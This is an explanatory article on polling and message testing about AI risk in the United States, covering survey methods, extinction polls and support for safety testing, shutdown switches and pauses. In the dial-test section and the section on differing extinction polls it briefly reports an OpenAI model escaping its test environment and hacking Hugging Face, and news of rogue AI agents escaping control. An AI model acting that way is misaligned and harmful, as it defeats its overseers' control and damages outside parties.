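# Polling and Message Testing on AI Risk: Extinction, Jobs, Children and National Security

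## What the polls and message tests measure

Since 2023, pollsters, campaign groups and academics have asked the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity, whether governments should regulate it, and which descriptions of its dangers are convincing. Most of this research comes from the United States. Some of the researchers are university political scientists, while others work for organisations that want stricter AI laws and are looking for wording that will help get them passed.

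### The extinction statement and other framings

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among its many signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Microsoft executives also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Within four days Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, was polling a sample of American adults on the same statement.

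A framing describes a subject through one chosen consideration. An extinction framing focuses on the possibility that AI could kill everyone or permanently escape human control. Campaigners can choose from many other framings. The sentences below are illustrations, not quotations from real campaigns, but their themes match those in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) and in a survey by Blue Rose Research (2026), which tests messages for Democrats.

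| Framing | Sample sentence |
|---|---|
| Jobs | "AI is taking entry-level jobs, and nobody has a plan for the young people who needed them." |
| Children | "Children are growing attached to chatbots that nobody has tested for safety." |
| Misuse | "With AI's help, a terrorist could make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid." |
| Race | "If America slows down, China will have the most powerful AI first." |

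Jobs and children, like scams and loss of privacy, are present-harm framings, meaning that they concern harms people already see or expect soon. Misuse and race are both security framings, but they support different policies. Fear of a terrorist with a chatbot is a reason to restrict powerful AI, while fear of China is a reason to build it faster or to keep advanced chips away from Chinese buyers. A pollster who reports that "national security" messages do well therefore also needs to tell legislators which of the two framings the messages used.

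### Belief, worry, support, salience and action

Whether a framing works depends on what the researcher measures. Studies in this field measure five things: belief that a risk is real, worry about it, support for a policy, salience, and action.

A person who agrees that AI "threatens humanity" may mean that disaster is probable, or only that it would be very bad. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 American voters and 120 AI experts to rate separately how likely each of 18 dangers was and how much damage it would do. Both groups thought existential dangers, such as the collapse of civilisation, were less likely but more damaging than economic or ethical ones. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, suspected that a question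 in their first study had mixed likelihood with impact, and separated the two in the next.

People can agree with a statement about AI risk without worrying much about AI. In the Rethink Priorities poll, an estimated 59% of adults agreed with the extinction statement, but 68% worried at most "only a little bit" about AI's effects in their daily lives.

Support means favouring a particular law or rule when asked about it. Salience is how high people rank an issue among those that matter to them or decide their vote. Salience matters because politicians can safely ignore an opinion that nobody votes on. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that when salience is low, elites and institutions settle policy among themselves, whatever the majority prefers. Action means signing a petition, calling a representative, giving money or changing a vote.

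These measures can give very different results for the same person. Suppose Dana, a 46-year-old nurse in Ohio, tells an interviewer that AI could cause a catastrophe, that this concerns her a great deal, and that she strongly favours a law requiring safety tests. Asked what will decide her vote, she names grocery prices and the cost of her mother's care, and she ranks AI tenth on a list of twelve issues. A month later a campaign emails her a petition for that law, and she deletes it unread. In November she votes for a candidate without knowing that he opposes the law. Dana has not lied or contradicted herself. A newspaper reporting support for safety testing would count her as a supporter, although she has never called her senator about it.

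### How a poll is made

Pollsters interview perhaps a thousand people to estimate what a whole country thinks. In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. For its May 2026 poll, Fox News (2026) had its pollsters draw 1,002 registered voters at random from a national voter file and reach them by telephone or text message. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports results from a probability-based online panel. Many AI polls instead use opt-in panels, which are cheaper and consist of people who have volunteered to answer surveys.

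No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. Suppose half of a sample are college graduates but only a third of adults are. The pollster then counts each graduate as two thirds of a person and each non-graduate as one and a third. Weighting corrects only for traits the pollster measures. People who join online panels may well be more at ease with technology than others of the same age and education, which could bias a survey about AI. Rethink Priorities checked for this by also weighting on how often people use the internet and found little difference, though that check could not account for people who are never online.

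The margin of error expresses how far a result may stray because the pollster interviewed a sample and not everyone. Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, call it "wiggle room". For a simple random sample, at the customary 95% confidence level, the formula is

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the share giving an answer and *n* is the number of people. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters usually report it for *p* = 0.5. With 1,000 people it comes to 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. A reported 50% therefore stands for something between about 47% and 53%.

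The margin of error for the 350 Republicans in that sample is 1.96 × √(0.25/350) = 0.052, or 5.2 points. If the sample also has 350 Democrats, the margin on the difference between the two groups is √(5.2² + 5.2²), or about 7.4 points, because both figures can be off. A poll in which 62% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans favour a law is therefore no good evidence of a partisan gap (a difference between the parties' answers to one question at one time). If the measured gap is larger in a second poll of the same size, sampling error is a plausible explanation unless the increase is more than 10 points.

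These margins are best cases, because weighting widens them, by about 5% in the college example above. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* calls this the design effect and says pollsters who leave it out overstate their precision. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' professional association, restricts the margin to probability samples. Sponsors of opt-in polls often report one anyway. For instance, the AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) gives a margin of 2.1% for 3,969 likely voters from web panels.

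Sampling is only one source of error. AAPOR's *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations* describes reported margins as generally too low, because they leave out errors caused by people the poll missed, people who refused and misleading questions. For example, 59% agreed with the extinction statement in June 2023, but a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute the next month got 70% with identical wording, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Chance in sampling alone is unlikely to produce an eleven-point difference. One poll estimated the views of adults and the other sampled voters, and they used different panels.

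### Questions about an unfamiliar subject

Few people have settled views on the testing of AI models, as most do on taxes or abortion, and many will make up an answer when an interviewer asks. These opinions are sincere but weak, and they change easily with the wording of the question. A Blue Rose Research survey provides an example, probably an unintended one. In it, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job within a year because of AI, while 52% were concerned about losing a job within a year for any reason. Anyone concerned about the first should also be concerned about the second, so the first figure should not be higher. The four-point gap could be noise, particularly if different people answered the two questions, but more likely the mention of AI prompted a worry that the general question did not.

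Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes, is a worse problem on subjects like AI risk. Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, randomly gave people opposite versions of the same yes-or-no questions. A follow-up article, *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, reports that acquiescence inflates estimates of some conspiracy beliefs by upward of 50%, with the young and the less educated among those most affected. A poll that asks whether people agree with the extinction statement is open to this error. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* recommends offering two opposed statements and asking which comes closer to the respondent's view.

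Question order also matters. In December 2008 Pew Research Center found that 78% of Americans were dissatisfied with the state of the country, but 88% were when the question came right after one about President Bush. An AI survey that asks ten questions about deepfakes, lost jobs and suicidal teenagers before asking about regulation primes its respondents in much the same way. Measures of how much an issue matters to people are especially sensitive to question order, and offering a list of answers distorts them too. After the 2008 election, 35% of voters named the economy as the issue that mattered most to them when they answered in their own words, compared with 58% when they chose from a list.

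People support a policy more readily when the question doesn't mention its drawbacks. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when Pew Research Center added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Forced trade-offs, which make people choose between two goods such as safety and speed, partly correct for this, but whoever writes the two options can tilt the choice. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1* describes an earlier poll in which voters chose between laws to make chatbots safer for children and laws to "advance and subsidize the AI industry". It is hard to imagine the second option winning, and a fairer alternative, such as faster medical research, might have done better.

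Poll sponsors can have an interest in the results. The AI Policy Institute, for example, states openly that it exists to educate people about the need for public oversight of AI. Critics of the polls can have interests too. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, accuses Blue Rose of leading questions and false choices, and also dismisses the poll as anti-business populism. A sponsor rarely needs to falsify anything, since it chooses the questions and decides which answers to publish. Readers can guard against this by checking the exact wording and trusting a result more when a pollster with no stake finds something similar.

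### What each kind of study can show

An ordinary poll is the weakest evidence of whether a message changes minds. It records how people answer one wording at one time. Repeating the poll with the same wording can reveal a trend, but not its cause.

A message test compares reactions to several messages on the same subject. Many such tests have no control group of comparable people who see no message. Using a format called MaxDiff, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Respondents cannot call every message "very convincing", so the method separates messages sharply. But some message will rank first even if none of the 18 would persuade anyone, and the lowest-ranked message may still be persuasive. The researchers also asked which messages would make people most likely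 to act, but this question measures respondents' predictions rather than their actions.

Dial tests, in which members of a focus group turn a dial to show approval or disapproval as they listen, have the same gap. Engagious ran two rounds, in July and August 2026, and rewrote the script in between to add an account of how an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. The firm reports a sizable persuasive effect and may be right, but it changed other arguments in the script at the same time and had no group hear the old version in August for comparison.

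Survey experiments can measure a message's effect because they assign people at random to read it or not. In three studies, Hoes and Gilardi assigned a total of 10,800 people to read headlines about AI's existential dangers, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read no headlines. The groups were alike at the start, so the researchers could attribute later differences to the headlines. In two of the studies, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause such catastrophes by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect was real but modest, and the researchers measured it in an online survey where participants faced no opposing arguments.

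Observed behaviour ranks highest as a measure of salience and action because it records what people did rather than what they say they would do. On its own, it explains little about why they did it. Trippenbach and colleagues show that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. The timing suggests that the coverage may have prompted the searches, but searching for a topic doesn't show that it will affect someone's vote. The researchers call this evidence illustrative but limited. The best design assigns messages at random and then counts what people do. Hoes and Gilardi went some way towards this by including petition signing among their outcomes.

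None of these methods can predict how years of political argument will change opinion, so writers on AI usually turn to climate change for comparison. The forum post *Effective AI Outreach* says the science on climate was clear decades before governments took serious action. Climate change is also the standard warning, because American opinion on it split by party during that time.

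## Polls on whether AI could end humanity

### The question YouGov repeats

Our World in Data, a research website, notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare because most surveys record a single moment. Extinction is a partial exception, as the polling firm YouGov has asked Americans since April 2023 how concerned, if at all, they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Respondents can choose very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned, or not sure.

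YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) surveyed 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023 and found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. When YouGov asked again that November, the total was 43%. MarketingProfs, a trade site for marketers, reports that it was down to 36% at the end of 2024. YouGov (2025) puts it at 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. Concern fell after the publicity of spring 2023 and had mostly recovered two years later. The fall is too large to be plausibly explained by sampling error. The recovery is less certain, because the measured rise between the two 2025 surveys was six points, only slightly more than the margin of error on the difference, which is about 5.7 points.

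The most recent figures come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, an article from around September 2026. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). If liberals make up about a quarter of adults, their 19-point rise adds nearly five points to the national figure. Unless moderates have become less concerned, roughly half of Americans are now concerned, only slightly more than in April 2023.

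Any recent rise probably came late, since general unease about AI hardly changed between early 2025 and early 2026. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), conducted in March, 47% picked "concerned" from a list of feelings about advances in AI. The share was also 47% in YouGov's *AI* (2026), conducted at the start of April.

The first result could have been inflated because, just before the extinction question, respondents had read one about pausing AI development that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". After complaints about this, YouGov ran a second survey of 1,000 citizens within days. It moved the pause question later and let people say that it was impossible for AI to end the human race, which 10% did. The result was again 46%, which is good evidence that the pause question had not inflated the first figure. However, the second survey had prompts of its own, since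 it asked about the end of humanity in general and about eight other possible causes.

In early 2026 YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but that question did not name AI, so the result does not belong in the series.

An older YouGov series tracks what Britons see as the top threats to human survival. It had run for six years when *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reported a sudden 10-point rise in the share naming AI. The extinction statement had recently been in the headlines, so publicity is the most likely cause. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* (September 2026) reports that worry is rising again, though it covers AI's impact in general.

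### "Likely", "possible" and "concerned"

Three other American polls from 2026 seem to contradict one another. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll for the online magazine The Argument in which 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a passage about a September Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported the same month that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival.

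| Poll | Sample | What people judged | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June, reported by Jain | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity going extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |
| Politico, September, quoted by Goddard | Americans | AI destroying humanity | A real possibility | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University, September | US adults | Future AI systems potentially threatening human survival | Very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) | 73% |

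The question wording in all three rows comes from the publishers' paraphrases, so the actual questions may have differed slightly. The other answers in the Quinnipiac poll were "not so concerned" (14%) and "not concerned at all" (11%).

The three results can all be true of the same public. A voter who puts the chance of extinction at 5% would not call it likely, but she might well call it a real possibility. She would also have good reason to be concerned, as most homeowners would be about a 5% chance of a house fire this year. She would be left out of The Argument's 27% but included in the Politico and Quinnipiac figures.

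Many people take "likely" to mean a better than even chance, but the total who choose it also depends on the answer scale. If a pollster offers "somewhat likely" and adds it to "very likely", the total will include people with much lower odds in mind. People can agree that extinction is "a real possibility" at even lower odds. Only 10% told YouGov in April 2023 that extinction by AI was impossible, so a question about whether it was merely possible might have drawn agreement from most of the rest. The word "real" presumably lowered Politico's figure.

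"Concerned" is the hardest of the three to interpret. It mixes likelihood with severity, and answers can also reflect how anxious people feel, as Rethink Priorities points out about YouGov's question. Ratings of concern and likelihood can differ widely. In YouGov's second survey, 62% thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it.

For AI, though, the two figures in that survey were nearly equal, with 44% thinking extinction at least somewhat likely and 46% concerned about it. The choice between "likely" and "concerned" therefore probably doesn't explain the whole 46-point gap between The Argument and Quinnipiac.

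One difference is that YouGov asked about the end of the human race, whereas Quinnipiac asked about systems that could potentially threaten human survival. A system might threaten survival and then be stopped, so it is easier to be concerned about the threat than to expect humanity to end.

Another difference is how the polls treat people with no opinion. In April 2023, 13% of YouGov's respondents chose "not sure", while only 2% gave no answer in the September Quinnipiac poll. Quinnipiac's telephone interviewers read out four levels of concern without offering "don't know", as Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows for a March poll. Leaving out YouGov's unsure respondents raises its 46% to 53%, so the lack of a "don't know" option could raise the result by several points.

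General unease about AI may also have raised the Quinnipiac figure. In March, when Quinnipiac University simply asked how concerned people were about AI, 38% were very concerned and 42% somewhat concerned. Six months later, 38% also answered "very concerned" to the survival question. Some of them may fear extinction in particular, but the match suggests that many were answering about AI as a whole.

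Some of the gap may reflect a real change in opinion. The Argument polled before a summer of news about AI agents escaping control, and the other two polls came afterward. Quinnipiac University's release begins with the "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Such news could have moved opinion by several points. But the largest swing YouGov has measured among all adults with its repeated question is ten points over 20 months, which is far smaller and slower than a rise from 27% to 73% in four months.

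Even careful writers confuse "could" with "likely". According to Jain's headline, voters think AI "could" end humanity, but the poll asked what was likely. Politico's result suggests that more than twice as many voters would have agreed if the question had used "could".

### Time limits and the 2023 baseline

In YouGov's poll, 17% thought extinction by AI very likely and 27% thought it somewhat likely, for a total of 44%. The question set no time limit, so those answers could include people who expected extinction centuries from now. Later that month, Rethink Priorities asked about specific periods. It surveyed 2,444 adults from the online panel Prolific and adjusted the results to match the population. An estimated 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely".

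The time limit clearly mattered, because the same respondents gave both answers and the share more than doubled with the longer period. It may not explain the whole gap between 22% and 44%. Rethink Priorities also let hesitant respondents choose "slightly likely", which fell below its cut-off. Some of them might have chosen YouGov's "somewhat likely", which counted towards the 44%. The two organisations also used different panels.

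Only YouGov's repeated question about concern supports a claim about change since 2023. It suggests a rise of around five points, though the surveys differ in length, in the questions that came first and in whether they covered all adults or only citizens. Comparing Quinnipiac's 73% with YouGov's 46% from 2023 would give a misleading rise of 27 points. The Argument's 27% is higher than Rethink Priorities' 22% and much lower than YouGov's 44%, but neither gap can be read as a change in opinion, because the samples differ and the scales and time limits may too. Politico's 63% has no counterpart in the 2023 polls by Rethink Priorities or YouGov.

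### People using AI or AI acting alone

In the same September poll, Quinnipiac University asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. More people chose humans using AI (52%) than autonomous agents (33%). Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% had no opinion. The question contrasts misuse with loss of control, the risk that is central to most extinction framings.

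Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm than about rogue agents. The data don't support "much more", because the question measured how many people lean each way, not how strongly. Someone who finds the two dangers almost equally frightening counts the same as someone who thinks rogue agents are science fiction.

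Many of the 52% probably also worry about agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), reporting a poll from the same month, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. If more than half have that worry but only a third rank it first, many must worry about both but fear human misuse more.

The 33% figure does not measure belief in extinction, because "harm to humanity" could mean a wave of fraud or a long power cut. The two answers also overlap, because a criminal might release an agent that then picks its own targets. After the Hugging Face hack, a respondent could reasonably have blamed either the OpenAI model or the company running it.

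For campaigners the result is a reason to test misuse messages, since more people start out with that fear in first place.

### Whether people mean what they say

A sceptic can object to all these figures in two ways. First, people may say they are "very concerned" about extinction to show that they dislike AI or the companies building it. Such dislike is common. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Second, people may be making up a view on a subject they have never considered.

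The 2023 data give good reason to be sceptical of these polls. YouGov first asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it then asked about specific causes, 46% were concerned about AI and 66% about nuclear weapons. As with Blue Rose's questions about losing a job, the specific fears drew more concern than the general one that includes them. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific story more probable than the broader category that contains it.

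Other answers in that survey are hard to take literally. A quarter of Americans thought an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 18% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade. One in ten were concerned about all nine causes on the list. If those people would say they were concerned about anything, removing their answers lowers the AI figure from 46% to about 36%. This is a rough estimate of how much acquiescence there could be, since a few people may sincerely worry about everything.

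Making people choose removes much of this inflation. In August 2025 YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 citizens to name up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Comparing their choices with the 2023 likelihood ratings shows which fears survive:

| Cause | At least somewhat likely, April 2023 | Among up to three most likely, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 70% | 55% |
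| AI | 44% | 16% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

The surveys were more than two years apart, and every cause was bound to lose ground when respondents had only three choices, but some lost much more than others. Almost nobody still chose aliens, which suggests that the 25% was mostly noise. AI kept more than a third of its share, and nuclear war kept most. So some people do regard AI as one of the leading threats to the species, but far fewer than say they are concerned when asked. In 2023, when Rethink Priorities allowed only one choice, an estimated 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war. The difference between that 4% and the later 16% doesn't show a trend, because the later respondents had three choices.

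In two polls, people who reported knowing more about AI or using it more were more likely to be concerned that it would end the human race. This is evidence against the claim that the concern comes from ignorance. MarketingProfs reports that in late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of all adults. In YouGov's second 2023 survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

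Age could explain part of this. Young adults use AI more and rate their own knowledge of it more highly, and 60% of them were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of people over 65. The age gap was just as large for concern about extinction from any cause, so much of the pattern may have little to do with AI. Age is less likely to explain the results of Quinnipiac University's March poll, in which the generations were about equally concerned about AI in general. In that poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were "very concerned", compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The question was not about extinction, and people who claim to know a great deal may be wrong, but the result does show that strong concern about AI is not confined to people who feel ignorant of it.

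Expressive answers are harder to rule out. Researchers who study political beliefs sometimes pay people for correct answers to see whether partisan claims disappear when money is at stake, but they could not pay anyone for correctly predicting extinction. Rethink Priorities checked indirectly by asking people to estimate how many other Americans thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, reasoning that people who adjust their own answers for fear of seeming unhinged or naive have less reason to adjust their guesses about others. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, compared with the 9% who held the view themselves. If people had been exaggerating their own fears, the guesses might have been lower than 9%. But people may be bad at guessing what others think, and Rethink Priorities draws no firm conclusion.

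The answers are also somewhat consistent with each other. In the same survey, people who rated extinction within 50 years as more likely were more inclined to support a pause in AI research. Random answers would not produce this pattern, but a general dislike of AI could, so it is better evidence that respondents weren't answering carelessly than that they weren't venting.

Another objection is that people who truly expected extinction would think about little else, and few seem to. Daily worry about AI was as low in Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll as in its June one, with 72% worrying little or not at all. In Britain, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found around the time of the 2023 AI Safety Summit that 18% thought first of risks to humanity's survival when AI came up, while half thought first of its effects on everyday life,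 such as jobs. Nearly all of The Argument's 27% left AI out of their top two issues.

These results show that the belief has little effect on people's lives, but people may still hold it. Rethink Priorities found that expecting more harm than good from AI was more closely linked to daily worry than expecting extinction was. Its researchers suggest that losing a job is easier to picture, and to do something about, than human extinction.

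## Polls on safety testing, standards, pauses and state laws

Only a minority of Americans think AI is likely to end humanity, but most want the government to regulate it. In September 2026, 91% told Quinnipiac University that it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems, including 74% who called it very important. The next month, 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Neither question was about a particular rule, and hardly anyone objects to "guardrails" in the abstract. When pollsters name a policy, support ranges from 86% for independent safety standards to 16% for stopping states from regulating AI. For policies between those extremes, support depends heavily on what other options the poll offers.

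### Safety testing and independent standards

In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development, and 9% opposed it. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, includes a similar question that mentions no drawback. Of 2,000 adults, 76% thought companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them, 12% disagreed and 12% were unsure. The question came right after one about AI being used to develop biological or nuclear weapons and to blackmail users, which should have raised support. Support was still lower than in the Quinnipiac poll, partly because more people were unsure. Among those who took a side, it was 86%, compared with 91% in Quinnipiac's.

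The most detailed questions on testing come from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for public oversight of AI. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Respondents came from opt-in web panels. The institute weighted them by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. The party figures here are from the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which also gives the full question wording.

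| Question | For | Against, or for the alternative | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 72% | 72% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, over light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 76% | 64% |
| Required over voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 70% | 62% |
| A formal safety review process | 65% | 19% | 64% | 66% |
| Government-led over company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 67% | 61% |

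Respondents read an argument from each side before answering the questions about the bill and the formal review process. The argument against the bill, for example, was that it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. Support remained high and differed little by party. The question on federal testing for national security risks drew the least support, 59%. The AI Policy Institute acknowledges in its summary that the size of the majority "depends on the question".

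Pollsters began comparing AI with new drugs in 2023, when they asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. They had little else to ask about at the time. By 2026, policymakers in Washington were debating narrower questions, such as whether to require companies to submit their models for review or leave it voluntary.

A second survey also found that most Republican voters support mandatory testing. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) describes a May poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation. In that poll, 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory independent security testing, 17% preferred voluntary testing by the companies and 12% wanted no testing before release. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 62% of Republicans chose required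 review and 14% were unsure. Among those with an opinion, 72% chose required review. Both sponsors want more regulation, so the polls could share a bias, but their agreement suggests that neither result was a fluke.

Polls of all adults may slightly understate voters' support for regulating AI. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) used commercial voter files to verify its 2,840 respondents, and found that voters favoured regulating AI more than non-voters did.

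### Shutdown and human control

About eight in ten adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). The poll's design is among the best in this field. NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from its probability-based panel between 24 and 28 September, online and by telephone (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The margin of error, which accounts for weighting, is 2.9 points.

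Respondents rated several possible aims of government policy on AI, and could call all of them highly important. About as many gave that rating to human control as to protecting workers. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. Acquiescence should have raised all of these ratings, so it cannot explain why human control came out near the top. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans rated human control highly.

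The AI Policy Institute's figures on control are higher still, but weaker as evidence. It asked likely voters whether they agreed with three statements and gave no argument against any of them. It found that 86% (88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans) agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". On the second statement, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, with the parties one point apart. The third statement combined the claim that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI with the claim that Congress should ensure someone addresses it, so the poll can't show how many of the 84% who agreed accept the first claim.

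The off-switch item also doesn't show what respondents had in mind. The institute's report lists mechanisms ranging from cutting the power at a data centre to licensing the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. Voters who pictured a physical switch may not favour chip licensing, and pollsters did not ask them about it.

### The pace of AI development

In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow. More Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%) said too fast. In a Fox News poll, six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. TechRadar reports that 71% of Americans said the same in a YouGov poll for *The Economist*. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports the lowest figure, half of 1,502 registered voters. Alex Bores, a politician whom the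 AI industry spent money to defeat, commissioned that poll for a new organisation and had more to gain from a high figure than the other polls' sponsors.

*Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults. In it, 55% said slowing AI down would be a good thing, 13% said it would be a bad thing, and the remaining third had no view. Most respondents (69%) had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, which probably made the idea sound less extreme than it would have a year earlier.

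Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. The most popular was to slow down (47%), and another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety. In total, 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, while the remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, only 55% favoured a slowdown, but many respondents had no view. Among those who did, 81% thought slowing down would be good, which is closer to Quinnipiac's 77%.

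### Stopping until AI is safe

In the spring of 2023, pollsters asked Americans about pausing AI because an open letter had just called for a six-month pause. Those polls are now mainly of historical interest, because companies have since built the systems that the pause was meant to delay, and newer questions usually propose stopping until AI is safe, with no fixed end date.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 letter, found that just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on developing advanced AI until it is proven safe. Nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. These shares total well over 100%, so at least a third of respondents must have supported both. They may have strongly preferred one, but asking about support doesn't reveal which.

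The AI Policy Institute got around this problem by offering three policies two at a time:

- No regulation. AI systems would face no requirements, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
- Mandatory standards. Companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including measures to stop people from making bioweapons with AI and to stop AI from evading human control.
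- A ban. Building AI more powerful than today's would be illegal for the time being, until research proves that such systems would be safe.

Voters chose standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%, and standards over a ban by 66% to 21%. They also chose a ban over no regulation, by 63% to 17%. Standards were therefore the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in head-to-head contests.

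An agree/disagree question about the ban would not have revealed most of this. Because current law does little to restrict powerful AI, many people would have compared the ban with roughly no regulation, and a majority might well have agreed with it. But only 21% chose the ban when standards were the alternative. If the same people answered all three questions, as the published results suggest, then at least 42% of voters (63 minus 21) would support a ban on more powerful AI only if standards weren't an option. By the same arithmetic, at least 44% put standards first, at most 21% put a ban first, and at most 8% put no regulation first.

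The institute's "ban", the Future of Life Institute's "pause" and the "stop" option in Quinnipiac's question are much the same policy. Comparing the results shows how much people's answers depend on the alternatives they are offered.

| Poll | What people could choose instead | Share for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Not supporting a pause | Just under two thirds |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No regulation | 63% |
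| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Slowing down, or two other options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards | 21% |

Most Americans would support a pause, as campaigners say, but most would prefer something else, as opponents say. Between a fifth and a third seem to want a halt even when a milder policy is on offer. That is a large minority for a policy that would shut down the main business of several of the country's most valuable companies. Opposition to "superintelligent" AI is more common. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters oppose companies building it.

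Opinion on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, shifted similarly. When the alternative was a local data centre with no rules for its AI, 57% preferred to allow no new ones in their community. That fell to 38% when the alternative included safety rules and help for displaced workers. Opposition was between those figures, at 49%, when the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) simply asked 1,330 citizens about building data centres in their area, with 21% in favour and 30% neutral.

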